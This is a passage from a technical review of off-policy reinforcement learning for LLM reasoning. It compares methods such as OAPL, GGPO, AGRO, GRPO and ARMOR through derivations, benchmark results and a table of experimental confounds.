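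Without the sampler's probabilities, a trainer can't identify which wrong answers the policy has moved away from. A slightly lower baseline is then a reasonable first choice if the sampler receives new weights regularly, starting with an offset of −0.1 for rewards of 1 and −1. Dropping the penalties is safer when data will be reused for a long time or when runs keep collapsing, as DAPO's did on the search tasks. On hard problems, however, correct answers are scarce, so dropping the penalties would waste most of the compute spent on generation.

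These recommendations combine results from different setups, because none of the papers on TOPR, asymmetric REINFORCE and WAPO compares its method with the other two. Their experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters and training responses of at most 4,096 tokens, so it is uncertain how well the methods would work for long reasoning in larger models.

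## When regression on old data is stable and when it collapses

OAPL doesn't taper or drop its penalties on old wrong answers, and it has no clipping rule, yet Ritter and colleagues used it to train stably on data about 400 updates old. This may be partly because the sampler acts as a fixed teacher between synchronisations. In *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026) instead attribute the stability to the loss function. They argue that the regression's target is a more cautious policy than its derivation suggests, but only with a suitable baseline. Their runs became unstable when they used the baseline from OAPL's derivation.

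### What the squared loss optimises

Take one response with advantage $A$. Expanding OAPL's squared error for it gives

$$-\frac1{2\beta}\Big(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}-A\Big)^2=A\ln\pi(y)-\frac\beta2\Big(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\Big)^2+\text{constant}$$

Minimising the error is therefore the same as maximising the advantage-weighted log-probability minus a quadratic penalty. The first term alone is REINFORCE on fixed data, which has no limit on how far it pushes the log-probability. The penalty adds a limit because a quadratic term eventually outgrows a linear one. With an advantage of −0.25 and a temperature of 0.1, training stops lowering a wrong answer's probability once it has fallen to 8% of the sampler's, and raises it if it falls further.

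Responses can't all reach their individual stopping points, because the probabilities must sum to one. Let $\rho(y)=\pi(y)/\mu(y)$ be the ratio that the best policy gives a response. The task is to maximise the average of $A\ln\rho-\frac\beta2(\ln\rho)^2$ over the sampler's responses while keeping the average of $\rho$ at 1. With a Lagrange multiplier $\beta\tau$ for that constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives $(A-\beta\ln\rho)/\rho=\beta\tau$, or

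$$\ln\rho+\tau\rho=\frac A\beta$$

Sakhi and colleagues call the solution a *Lambert-tempered* policy, because solving for $\rho$ requires the Lambert W function, the inverse of $we^w$. OAPL's derivation is the case $\tau=0$, where the ratio is $e^{A/\beta}$.

### Cautious, exponential and unstable targets

The value of $\tau$ determines how strongly the policy responds to a large advantage:

| Advantage divided by $\beta$ | Ratio at $\tau=1$ (cautious) | Ratio at $\tau=0$ (exponential) | Ratio at $\tau=-0.1$ (unstable) |
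|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 148 | No solution |

Low advantages have nearly the same effect in all three columns. With a positive $\tau$, the ratio for high advantages grows roughly in proportion to the advantage instead of exponentially, so a few lucky rollouts can't end up with most of the probability. With a negative $\tau$, the ratio grows faster than the exponential, and a small error in the advantage can more than double the ratio.

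The average of $e^{A/\beta}$ over the sampler's responses determines $\tau$, so nobody sets $\tau$ directly. If that average is above 1, the exponential ratios would make the probabilities sum to more than 1, so $\tau$ must be positive to shrink them. If the average is below 1, $\tau$ is negative and increases them.

In the earlier example, a quarter of the responses are correct and the temperature is 0.1. Subtracting the average reward gives advantages of 0.75 and −0.25, and $\tau$ is 1.6. The ratios are 3.8 for correct answers and 0.07 for wrong ones, the same as those from Xu and colleagues' formula for Kimi's objective. The two match because adding a chi-squared penalty to the original problem leads to the same equation.

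Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, had already argued for such a penalty when training on a fixed set of human preferences. They showed that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent overfitting in that setting, whereas the chi-squared divergence produces *pessimism*, the principle of distrusting apparently good responses that the data barely cover. Sakhi and colleagues draw on this work in aiming for a $\tau$ of at least 1. They call the pessimism in OAPL implicit because the method's derivation does not require it.

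### Why adding a constant changes the target

Adding a positive constant to every advantage pulls the policy towards imitating the sampler once the data are old, because the score (the gradient of the log-probability) averages to zero only on fresh data. Lowering the baseline in asymmetric REINFORCE has the same effect. The pull is zero on average just after a synchronisation, when the two policies match, and it strengthens as they diverge.

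Adding $b$ to every advantage multiplies the average of $e^{A/\beta}$ by $e^{b/\beta}$, so even a small $b$ matters when $\beta$ is small. In the example above, adding 0.1 to both advantages raises $\tau$ from 1.6 to 2.1 and lowers the target policy's success rate from 95% to 88%.

*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* gives a theoretical reason to accept that drawback. Its guarantee for regression without a constant requires the old data to cover every policy that training might consider. With a positive constant, the data need to cover only the policy used for comparison, a condition that is much easier to satisfy. But the constant in that theorem shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of problems, so the theorem supports a small upward shift but not one of any fixed size.

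### Why OAPL needs two temperatures

OAPL's value estimate makes $e^{\hat A/\beta}$ average exactly 1 within every group. That seems to put the target at $\tau=0$, but a response's advantage also depends on which other responses happen to be in its group. A correct answer gets a higher advantage among wrong answers than among other correct ones, and the regression can fit only the average of these values, $\bar A(y)$. Since the exponential curves upwards, Jensen's inequality gives

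$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}\big[e^{\bar A(y)/\beta}\big]\le\mathbb E\big[e^{\hat A/\beta}\big]=1$$

The inequality is strict whenever a response's advantage varies between groups, so OAPL's formula, as stated, falls in the unstable regime for groups of finite size.

A higher temperature in the value estimate moves the estimate towards the group's average reward. The advantages then average close to zero, so by Jensen's inequality the average of $e^{A/\beta}$ is at least $e^0=1$, and $\tau$ is positive. Sakhi and colleagues give this as the reason the published OAPL runs use two temperatures, 1 for the value and 0.001 for the regression.

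Sakhi and colleagues replace the value estimate with a *shifted-mean advantage*, which has only one temperature:

$$A_i=R_i-\bar R+\beta$$

These advantages average exactly $\beta$, and another use of Jensen's inequality shows that $\tau$ is then at least 1.

Solving the equation for a hard problem shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the sampler succeeds 5% of the time, the groups contain four rollouts and the regression temperature is 0.1. Each version of the advantage then aims at a different policy:

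| Advantage | $\tau$ | Success rate of the target policy |
|---|---|---|
| OAPL, temperature 0.1 throughout | −0.10 | 72% |
| OAPL, value temperature raised to 1 | 0.35 | 53% |
| Reward minus group average | 0.49 | 50% |
| Shifted mean | 1.17 | 27% |

The shifted mean targets only slightly more than half the improvement that the plain group average does, though later rounds can recover the rest. "Unstable" is also a relative term. The exact solution of OAPL's KL-penalised problem would succeed 99.9% of the time, so even the first row targets a much smaller improvement than the policy in the derivation. The first row is aggressive only compared with the exponential of its own averaged advantages, which would give 39% after rescaling.

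### Tests on Qwen3-8B

Sakhi and colleagues compared single-temperature OAPL against the shifted mean by training Qwen3-8B on the math problems that Ritter and colleagues used. Both methods used groups of four rollouts, responses of up to 4,096 tokens and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. They tracked entropy and average accuracy on four math benchmarks.

At a lag of 32 updates, the shifted mean remained stable at temperatures of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. OAPL became unstable at low temperatures, with entropy falling rapidly and accuracy declining. Across lags of 32, 128 and 256 updates, OAPL's entropy collapsed at some lags and grew erratically at others, and its accuracy suffered in both cases. The shifted mean kept its entropy reasonably steady and reached higher accuracy.

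The two methods differ only in their advantages, so this is good evidence that the baseline can determine whether regression on old data is stable. The squared loss alone can't explain OAPL's stability, since the runs that collapsed used the same loss. But these results don't show that OAPL as published is unstable, because no run used separate temperatures. The original OAPL runs also had groups of eight and at least 128 responses per update. Sakhi and colleagues processed one problem on each of four GPUs, or 16 responses at a time, which probably made their gradients much noisier.

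The results come from one model with fairly short responses, and the paper does not report how many runs were done per setting. Ritter and colleagues allowed responses four times as long in their mathematics runs. They also scaled down any gradient with a norm above 0.001, a very tight limit that may have protected their runs from unusual batches.

### A baseline close to the best reward

The collapse at low temperatures has a simpler possible explanation than the shape of the target. In a group with one correct answer out of four, these are the advantages at a regression temperature of 0.001:

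| Advantage | Correct answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| OAPL, temperature 0.001 throughout | +0.001 | −0.999 |
| OAPL, value temperature raised to 1 | +0.643 | −0.357 |
| Shifted mean | +0.751 | −0.249 |

At a low temperature, OAPL's value estimate is almost equal to the best reward in the group. Correct answers then get almost no reinforcement, and nearly all of the update penalizes old wrong answers. The quadratic term would stop penalizing a wrong answer only after its log-probability had fallen by about 999. This is nearly the same as the scheme with rewards of 0 and −1 that Marek and Ryabinin found unstable in offline training. Le Roux and colleagues note that a positive baseline makes the policy more deterministic in their off-policy objective, which is consistent with the fall in entropy.

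The target policies can't easily explain the difference at this temperature. With a regression temperature of 0.001, all four target policies for the previous section's hard problem would succeed almost 100% of the time, whatever the sign of $\tau$. The added constant would be only 0.001, too small to matter much beside advantages of 0.75 and −0.25. The benefit therefore probably came from returning to the group's average reward, and the shift may have contributed little. The paper doesn't include a run with the unshifted average, which would test this.

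The two explanations mostly agree in practice, since both imply that the baseline should not be close to the best reward. They differ on whether the benefits of the shift outweigh its drawbacks. At a temperature of 0.1, the shift is large enough to slow learning on hard problems, and it also trains the model to imitate wrong answers when every answer in a group is wrong.

### Methods with the same target but different stability

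If the target policy determined stability, two methods with the same target should tolerate lag equally well. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) introduces GGPO and compares it with AGRO, which has the same target. Both methods train the policy to equalise the KL-penalised rewards within a group, and with unlimited data the same exponential policy, with $\tau=0$, minimises both losses.

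Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with AGRO and GGPO for 8,000 updates at a temperature of 0.01, with groups of eight. When the interval between synchronisations rose from 8 to 128 updates, AGRO's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 4.2 points from 45.1%, while GGPO's hardly changed, from 46.6% to 46.4%. Each accuracy is averaged over three runs.

An exponential target is thus not necessarily fragile, and sharing a target doesn't make two methods equally stable. The way each loss treats a response that is far from its target may matter more. AGRO minimises the variance of the penalised rewards, so a response's weight in the update grows with its log-ratio. GGPO replaces the variance with

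$$\beta\ln\Big(\frac1G\sum_i e^{a_i/\beta}\Big)-\frac1G\sum_i a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the penalised reward. Apart from a common scale, the gradient gives each response a weight between −1/8 and 7/8 in a group of eight, however far the policy has moved. The weights also sum to zero, so GGPO can use a low temperature without turning the update into penalties alone. Zhang and Zhang didn't test bounded weights separately, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

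They left OAPL out because it uses the sampler as its reference model, and they wanted to control the sampler and the reference separately. For AGRO and GGPO, they copied the trainer's weights into the reference every 160 updates. This schedule had a large effect. With the reference fixed at the starting model and an interval of 8 updates, GGPO scored only 33.0% and AGRO 41.5%, each in a single run. In Sakhi and colleagues' tests, a longer lag also meant an older reference, so some of OAPL's trouble at long lags may have come from the reference rather than the data.

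Refreshing the reference did not prevent accuracy from eventually declining when the policy trained on a permanently fixed set of rollouts. In a 400-update run, GGPO raised MATH-500 accuracy from 33.0% to 59.8% by update 240, after which it declined. AGRO also peaked at update 240. The policy had moved very far from its data by then. At update 160, importance weights for whole responses would already have reduced each block of 2,048 rollouts to an effective sample size of about two, yet GGPO kept improving for another 80 updates.

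## Direct comparisons of on-policy and off-policy training

GGPO can learn from rollouts that its policy would almost never generate, but that doesn't show that off-policy training is more stable than on-policy training when both are done well. A fair comparison also has to separate the effect of the data from the effect of the algorithm. A team can train GRPO on old rollouts or switch to an algorithm designed for them, and a difference in stability could come from either change.

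Research on training from human preferences has mostly favoured *online* training, which keeps generating new responses, over *offline* training, which uses one fixed dataset. *Humanline* (2025) describes a consensus in recent work that online training can achieve better results but takes more compute and time and is less stable. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, gave much stronger results with a middle option, in which the updated model periodically supplies new pairs.

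### The same algorithm on fresh and old data

The cleanest test keeps the algorithm fixed and changes only the age of the data. Marek and Ryabinin did this on Countdown and found that offline training was more stable than online training with rewards of 1 and 0, but less stable with group-centred rewards. However, even their online runs were not on-policy, because the sampler was perturbed.

*Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mroueh, Dupuis and colleagues, 2026) compares two forms of GRPO. The sampler receives new weights after every update in the on-policy form and after every ten updates in the off-policy form, where its weights are therefore zero to nine updates behind. Both forms use each batch of rollouts once.

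The paper, which appeared at the ICLR conference, gives a lower bound on how much an update improves the expected reward. Let $\mu$ be the sampler's policy, $\pi_k$ the current policy, $\pi$ the new one and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the sampler's rewards on a problem. For rewards between 0 and 1,

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_k)\ \ge\ \frac{J(\pi)-J(\mu)}{\sigma}-\frac{2(1-\sigma)}{\sigma}\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\mu)-2\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi_k,\mu)$$

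where TV is the total variation between two policies' distributions over whole responses. The first term is the new policy's expected GRPO advantage. The last term is the cost of lag, and it vanishes when the sampler has the current weights. The coefficient $(1-\sigma)/\sigma$ in the middle term is 1 if the sampler solves half of its attempts, about 9 if it solves 1%, and unlimited as the rewards become identical. This gives a theoretical reason to leave out groups with uniform rewards, as DAPO does.

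But the bound can't guarantee an improvement. With rewards between 0 and 1, $J(\pi)-J(\mu)$ is at most $\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\mu)$ and $\sigma$ is at most 0.5, so the right-hand side is never positive. Suppose the sampler solves a problem half the time, there is no lag, and the new policy always solves it by writing only the sampler's correct answers. The true gain is 0.5, but the bound guarantees only that the reward won't fall. The theorem explains why large gaps between policies are risky, but not why either form of GRPO should work.

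Off-policy GRPO clearly beat on-policy GRPO in only one setting, training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K. On-policy GRPO was unstable and peaked at 45%, while off-policy GRPO was stable and reached 50%. The standard deviation over three seeds was between 0.3 and 3 points. However, masking groups with uniform rewards also made on-policy GRPO stable and let it reach 50%. Every advantage in such a group is already zero, so masking can only have helped by removing the KL penalty on those problems or by changing how the loss averages over the batch. The instability therefore probably did not come from training on fresh data.

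On-policy and off-policy training performed about equally well on larger models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, trained for one pass over about 40,000 mathematical problems, scored at most 32.3% on AIME 2024 with on-policy training and 32.5% with off-policy training. Its best scores on MATH500 were 87.0% and 87.2%, respectively. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model ended with a training reward of about 50% under both methods, although its KL divergence from the starting model spiked at times in the off-policy run. The off-policy run was 1.35 times as fast because it copied weights to the sampler less often.

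So a lag of up to nine updates did no visible harm, but off-policy GRPO was not more stable than on-policy GRPO with the mask. Mroueh and colleagues first posted the paper in May 2025, before the numerical gap between sampler and trainer was widely known. Their objective doesn't correct for this gap, so their "on-policy" runs have zero lag but still include any mismatch the software produced.

### GGPO against GRPO and AGRO

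Zhang and Zhang varied both the algorithm and the lag. Their Qwen3-1.7B-Base runs, described earlier, used about 73,000 mathematical problems and responses of up to 2,048 tokens. GRPO, AGRO and GGPO had the same batch sizes, problem order and learning rate. The table gives accuracy at the end of training, pooled over all the problems in five benchmarks. The first and last rows average three seeds, and the middle row comes from a single seed.

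| Updates between synchronisations | GRPO | GRPO with truncated importance sampling | AGRO | GGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 42.6% | Not run | 45.1% | 46.6% |
| 64 | 42.2% | Not run | 41.9% | 46.6% |
| 128 | 39.0% | 40.7% | 40.9% | 46.4% |

During training, GGPO's MATH-500 scores rose more slowly than those of the other two methods at first and overtook them later, so a short test could have ranked GGPO last. At the end of training, it also solved more problems when given 32 attempts, 73.9% compared with 69.4% for GRPO and 62.7% for the starting model. GGPO's lead was smaller on Qwen3-4B-Base, where a single run of each method scored 57.0% for GGPO, 55.8% for AGRO and 55.5% for GRPO.

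These scores were measured at the end of training, so a late collapse would have lowered them. GRPO didn't collapse in any of these runs, and it lost less than half a point when the interval rose from 8 to 64 updates. GGPO's main advantage over GRPO at moderate lag is therefore accuracy, and most of that advantage is already present at the shortest interval. Older data didn't improve GGPO either, so the benefit came from the method, which includes the refreshed reference. Refreshing GRPO's reference on the same schedule left its score at 42.4%, so the refresh alone doesn't explain the gap.

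The experiment has no on-policy baseline, because the data can be seven updates old even at the shortest interval. The GRPO runs also used the sampler's recorded probabilities with no further correction for numerical mismatch. In the VeXact study, this version of GRPO lost more than half its reward on another 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, so some of GGPO's lead could come from tolerating mismatch better.

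Truncated importance sampling recovered 1.7 points at the longest interval, but Zhang and Zhang didn't test it at the shortest. Their version also changed the reference policy for clipping. Plain GRPO limits how far the policy moves from the sampler, which may be 127 updates old, while the corrected version limits how far it moves from the trainer's own weights at most seven updates earlier. The gain may come from this looser limit rather than the importance weights.

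### Training on one fixed dataset

In Zhang and Zhang's offline runs, plain GRPO was the most stable method but improved the least. It raised MATH-500 accuracy from 33.0% to 39.6%, with almost no decline along the way, because its clipping kept the policy close to the fixed sampler. GGPO, AGRO and GRPO with truncated importance sampling each gained 25 to 27 points by update 240, then lost 11 to 16 points by update 400. All three still finished above plain GRPO.

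Lu, Fan and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim for offline training in *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5*, which describes a model for mathematics. (This Lu is not the one who measured mismatch on different chips.) They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 666,000 worked solutions from a DeepSeek model. The fine-tuned model then wrote eight answers to each of 6,068 hard problems, and another language model judged whether they were correct. After filtering, 14,512 correct answers and 15,703 wrong ones remained. Training on these for 800 updates, about 3.4 passes, raised the score from 85.7% to 90.9% on AIME 2024 and from 84.2% to 85.6% on AIME 2025.

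The loss that they minimised is

$$L=-\sum_i R_i\,\bar\pi(y_i),\qquad \bar\pi(y)=\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\ln\pi(y)\Big)$$

with rewards of 1 and −1. Here $\bar\pi$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Since it lies between 0 and 1, lowering the probability of a wrong answer can improve the loss only by a limited amount. The gradient weights each answer by $\bar\pi$, so a wrong answer whose tokens average a log-probability of −0.3 has a weight of 0.74, but at −5 the weight is only 0.007. This fades the penalties much as TOPR does, although it also fades the reinforcement of unlikely correct answers. Lu and colleagues trained in FP16 with a learning rate that fell from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$, two further choices that may have helped.

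Lu and colleagues claim "superior training stability and efficiency" over online methods such as GRPO. Part of the argument is sound, because drift can't compound when the sampler never changes. But they report no online run, and their evidence for stability is one run of 800 updates. Their only direct comparison is with the model they started from, and the gain of 1.4 points on AIME 2025 amounts to less than half a problem. They concede that the quality of the dataset limits what offline training can achieve, and they recommend offline training for models that are already strong.

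Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026) found in *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* that offline training of code models can collapse completely. They trained six models on 8,321 human-written Python submissions to 609 programming problems, with a recorded test result for each submission. They used REINFORCE with a group baseline and no clipping or importance weights, and trained each model for ten passes at several learning rates. The test was how many problems each model solved in MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks. The table shows the best learning rate for each model.

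| Model | Before training | Peak (pass) | After ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | 0% | 48% (4) | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 13% | 54% (2) | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 64% | 79% (1) | 0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 56% | 57% (5) | 57% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 3% | 34% (4) | 11% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0% | 9% (1) | 0% |

The peaks exaggerate how much the models learned about programming. In the paper's examples, the smallest model repeated the problem and then wrote nonsense before training, so part of its gain came from learning to answer with a program. Anand and colleagues also chose the learning rate and the pass using MBPP itself. Another run of the smallest model on the original data, apparently with the same settings, peaked at 42% instead of 48%.

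The collapses are harder to dismiss, since five of the six models lost most of their gains. Anand and colleagues attribute them to growing variance in the log-probabilities of the dataset's tokens. The variance stayed below 0.12 at learning rates of $10^{-6}$ or less, but exceeded 3,000 in two runs that fell to 0%. Tokens in wrong programs usually fell further behind the model's preferred tokens than those in correct programs did. Unlimited penalties on fixed data should produce this pattern, so the variance may be a symptom rather than the cause. Anand and colleagues propose using the variance to decide when to stop training, but they didn't test whether controlling it prevents collapse.

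The learning rates probably mattered too. Most of the best rates were between $10^{-5}$ and $3\times10^{-5}$, ten to thirty times the rate in Zhang and Zhang's runs. At $10^{-5}$, the smallest model peaked at 33% and was still at 23% after ten passes, while at $2\times10^{-6}$ it stayed at 0%. A fixed dataset therefore removes one source of instability but doesn't protect against penalties that never fade or updates that are too large.

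### Over-optimisation and ARMOR

A collapse lowers the reward on the training problems, but in *over-optimisation* that reward keeps rising while accuracy on new problems falls. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports over-optimisation in Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with DAPO. Training reward and response length rose steadily, but accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked at around step 140 and then declined.

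The checker scores both sets of problems correctly, so the model isn't exploiting a faulty reward. Huang and colleagues think the model settles on a few solution patterns that work on the training problems but generalise poorly. Numerical mismatch probably doesn't explain this by itself, because it should also hurt the training reward. The two failures need different monitoring, because a team watching only the training reward would catch a collapse but mistake over-optimisation for progress. Offline training makes the two harder to tell apart, because its rewards are fixed in advance. The late decline in Zhang and Zhang's offline runs could involve either failure.

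A KL penalty is the usual way to limit over-optimisation. Huang and colleagues resumed training from the best checkpoint with a KL penalty for moving away from it. Coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the decline, and a coefficient of 1 prevented it but also stopped the model from improving.

They attribute the problem to the direction of the KL divergence used as the penalty. Suppose the reference model uses two solution methods equally often, and the trained policy uses one of them 99.9% of the time. The penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is only 0.69, while the reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, is 2.76. The usual penalty therefore stays fairly small even when the policy stops using a good method. In the experiments, larger penalty coefficients reduced $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ much more than $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$.

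ARMOR instead adds old data to on-policy training. Each group consists of fresh rollouts plus one *anchor*, a correct answer written by the reference model, which is an earlier checkpoint of the same model. The method also replaces the policy in the importance ratio with a mixture of the policy and the reference:

$$r^{\text{mix}}=\frac{\alpha\,\pi_\theta+(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\alpha\,\pi_{\text{old}}+(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

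This loosens the clipping on tokens that have a higher probability under the reference than under the old policy. With $\alpha=0.8$ and a clipping range of 0.2, a token with an old probability of 0.01 and a reference probability of 0.2 has an upper limit of 0.022 instead of 0.012.

Continuing training with ARMOR from DAPO's best checkpoint raised the average score on three sets of competition problems (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC) from 40.6% to 45.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 45.6% to 54.3% for Qwen3-8B-Base. The gain was only 1.7 points when starting from a checkpoint trained with QAE, which uses a quantile of the group's rewards as its baseline. The team chose all checkpoints by their AIME 2024 scores, which inflates that part of the average, but both DAPO-trained models also improved on AIME 2025 and AMC.

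The anchors seem to prevent the decline, while the mixture raises the peak. With anchors alone, training was stable but reached a lower peak, and with the mixture alone, accuracy rose above DAPO's peak and then fell. However, ARMOR also drops problems that the reference fails to solve, which may contribute to the stability. The results show that a small amount of old data can help a run generalise, but not that off-policy training avoids collapse, because the DAPO baseline hadn't collapsed.

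### What the comparisons hold fixed

The table adds the comparison of OAPL with GRPO by Ritter and colleagues.

| Study | Model and training data | Sampler receives new weights | Baseline | Seeds | Held fixed | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marek and Ryabinin | Qwen3-1.7B, Countdown | Never | Same algorithm, new weights every update | 3 | Algorithm and reward scheme | Deliberately perturbed sampler |
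| Ritter and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, mathematics | Every 50 updates | GRPO, lag of at most 1 | 3 | Model and rollouts per problem | Loss and lag both differ |
| Mroueh and colleagues, small model | Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | Every 10 updates | GRPO, every update | 3 | Learning rate and KL penalty | Masking also fixed the baseline |
| Mroueh and colleagues, larger models | 1.5B and 7B, mathematics | Every 10 updates | GRPO, every update | Not reported | Algorithm and settings | No collapse to prevent |
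| Zhang and Zhang, online | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, mathematics | Every 8 to 128 updates | GRPO and AGRO, same intervals | 3 at 8 and 128 | Learning rate, batches and updates | No on-policy run |
| Zhang and Zhang, offline | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, mathematics | Never | GRPO (plain and corrected) and AGRO | 3 | Rollouts and their order | No online run of the same length |
| Lu and colleagues | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, mathematics | Never | Starting model | 1 | Starting model | No online run |
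| Anand and colleagues | Six code models, 0.5B to 7B, Python | Never (people wrote the data) | Starting models | Not reported | Data and algorithm | No online run |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-8B-Base, mathematics | Every step, plus one anchor per group | DAPO and QAE | Not reported | Starting checkpoint | Problem filter also differs |

A different learning rate could change several of these results. Mroueh and colleagues used $5\times10^{-6}$ in the experiment where on-policy GRPO was unstable, and $10^{-6}$ on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, where both the on-policy and off-policy forms improved. Zhang and Zhang used the rate from their GRPO baseline for all three methods. A shared rate doesn't show how each method performs at its best, and a rate that is slightly too high can make a sound method look unstable.

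The methods also regularise the policy toward different models. OAPL regularises it toward the sampler, GGPO toward a reference that it updates during training, and Zhang and Zhang's GRPO toward the starting model. Since regularisation can prevent collapse by itself, an off-policy run may be more stable only because it regularises toward a better choice of model.

The runs also provide little evidence about large-scale training. Only Lu and colleagues trained a model with more than 8 billion parameters, and no run in the table used a mixture-of-experts model, where numerical mismatch is worst. Nearly all the training problems were mathematical. The much larger Qwen study of mixture-of-experts training found similar peak performance with and without lag once both kinds of run were stable, which suggests that off-policy data has no advantage.

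### A missing comparison

No study seems to have compared a method designed for off-policy data with a run free of numerical mismatch between training and inference. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* compared its zero-mismatch runs with ordinary sampling and standard corrections, but not with OAPL, GGPO or a similar method. The studies of OAPL and GGPO both used ordinary samplers. If an off-policy method trains stably where GRPO doesn't, the method could therefore be better, or numerical mismatch could have destabilized GRPO.

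The experiment looks feasible. VeXact and GGPO both build on the verl training library with FSDP as the trainer, and both teams used 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. A team could run GRPO and GGPO with each sampler, at zero lag and at a long interval, and tune the learning rate for every combination. If GRPO performed as well as GGPO at zero lag once the sampler matched the trainer, mismatch would explain the original difference. If GGPO still did better, the cause would be its loss or its refreshed reference. The runs would have to last thousands of updates, because GGPO starts slowly and GRPO's final collapse came late in one VeXact test.
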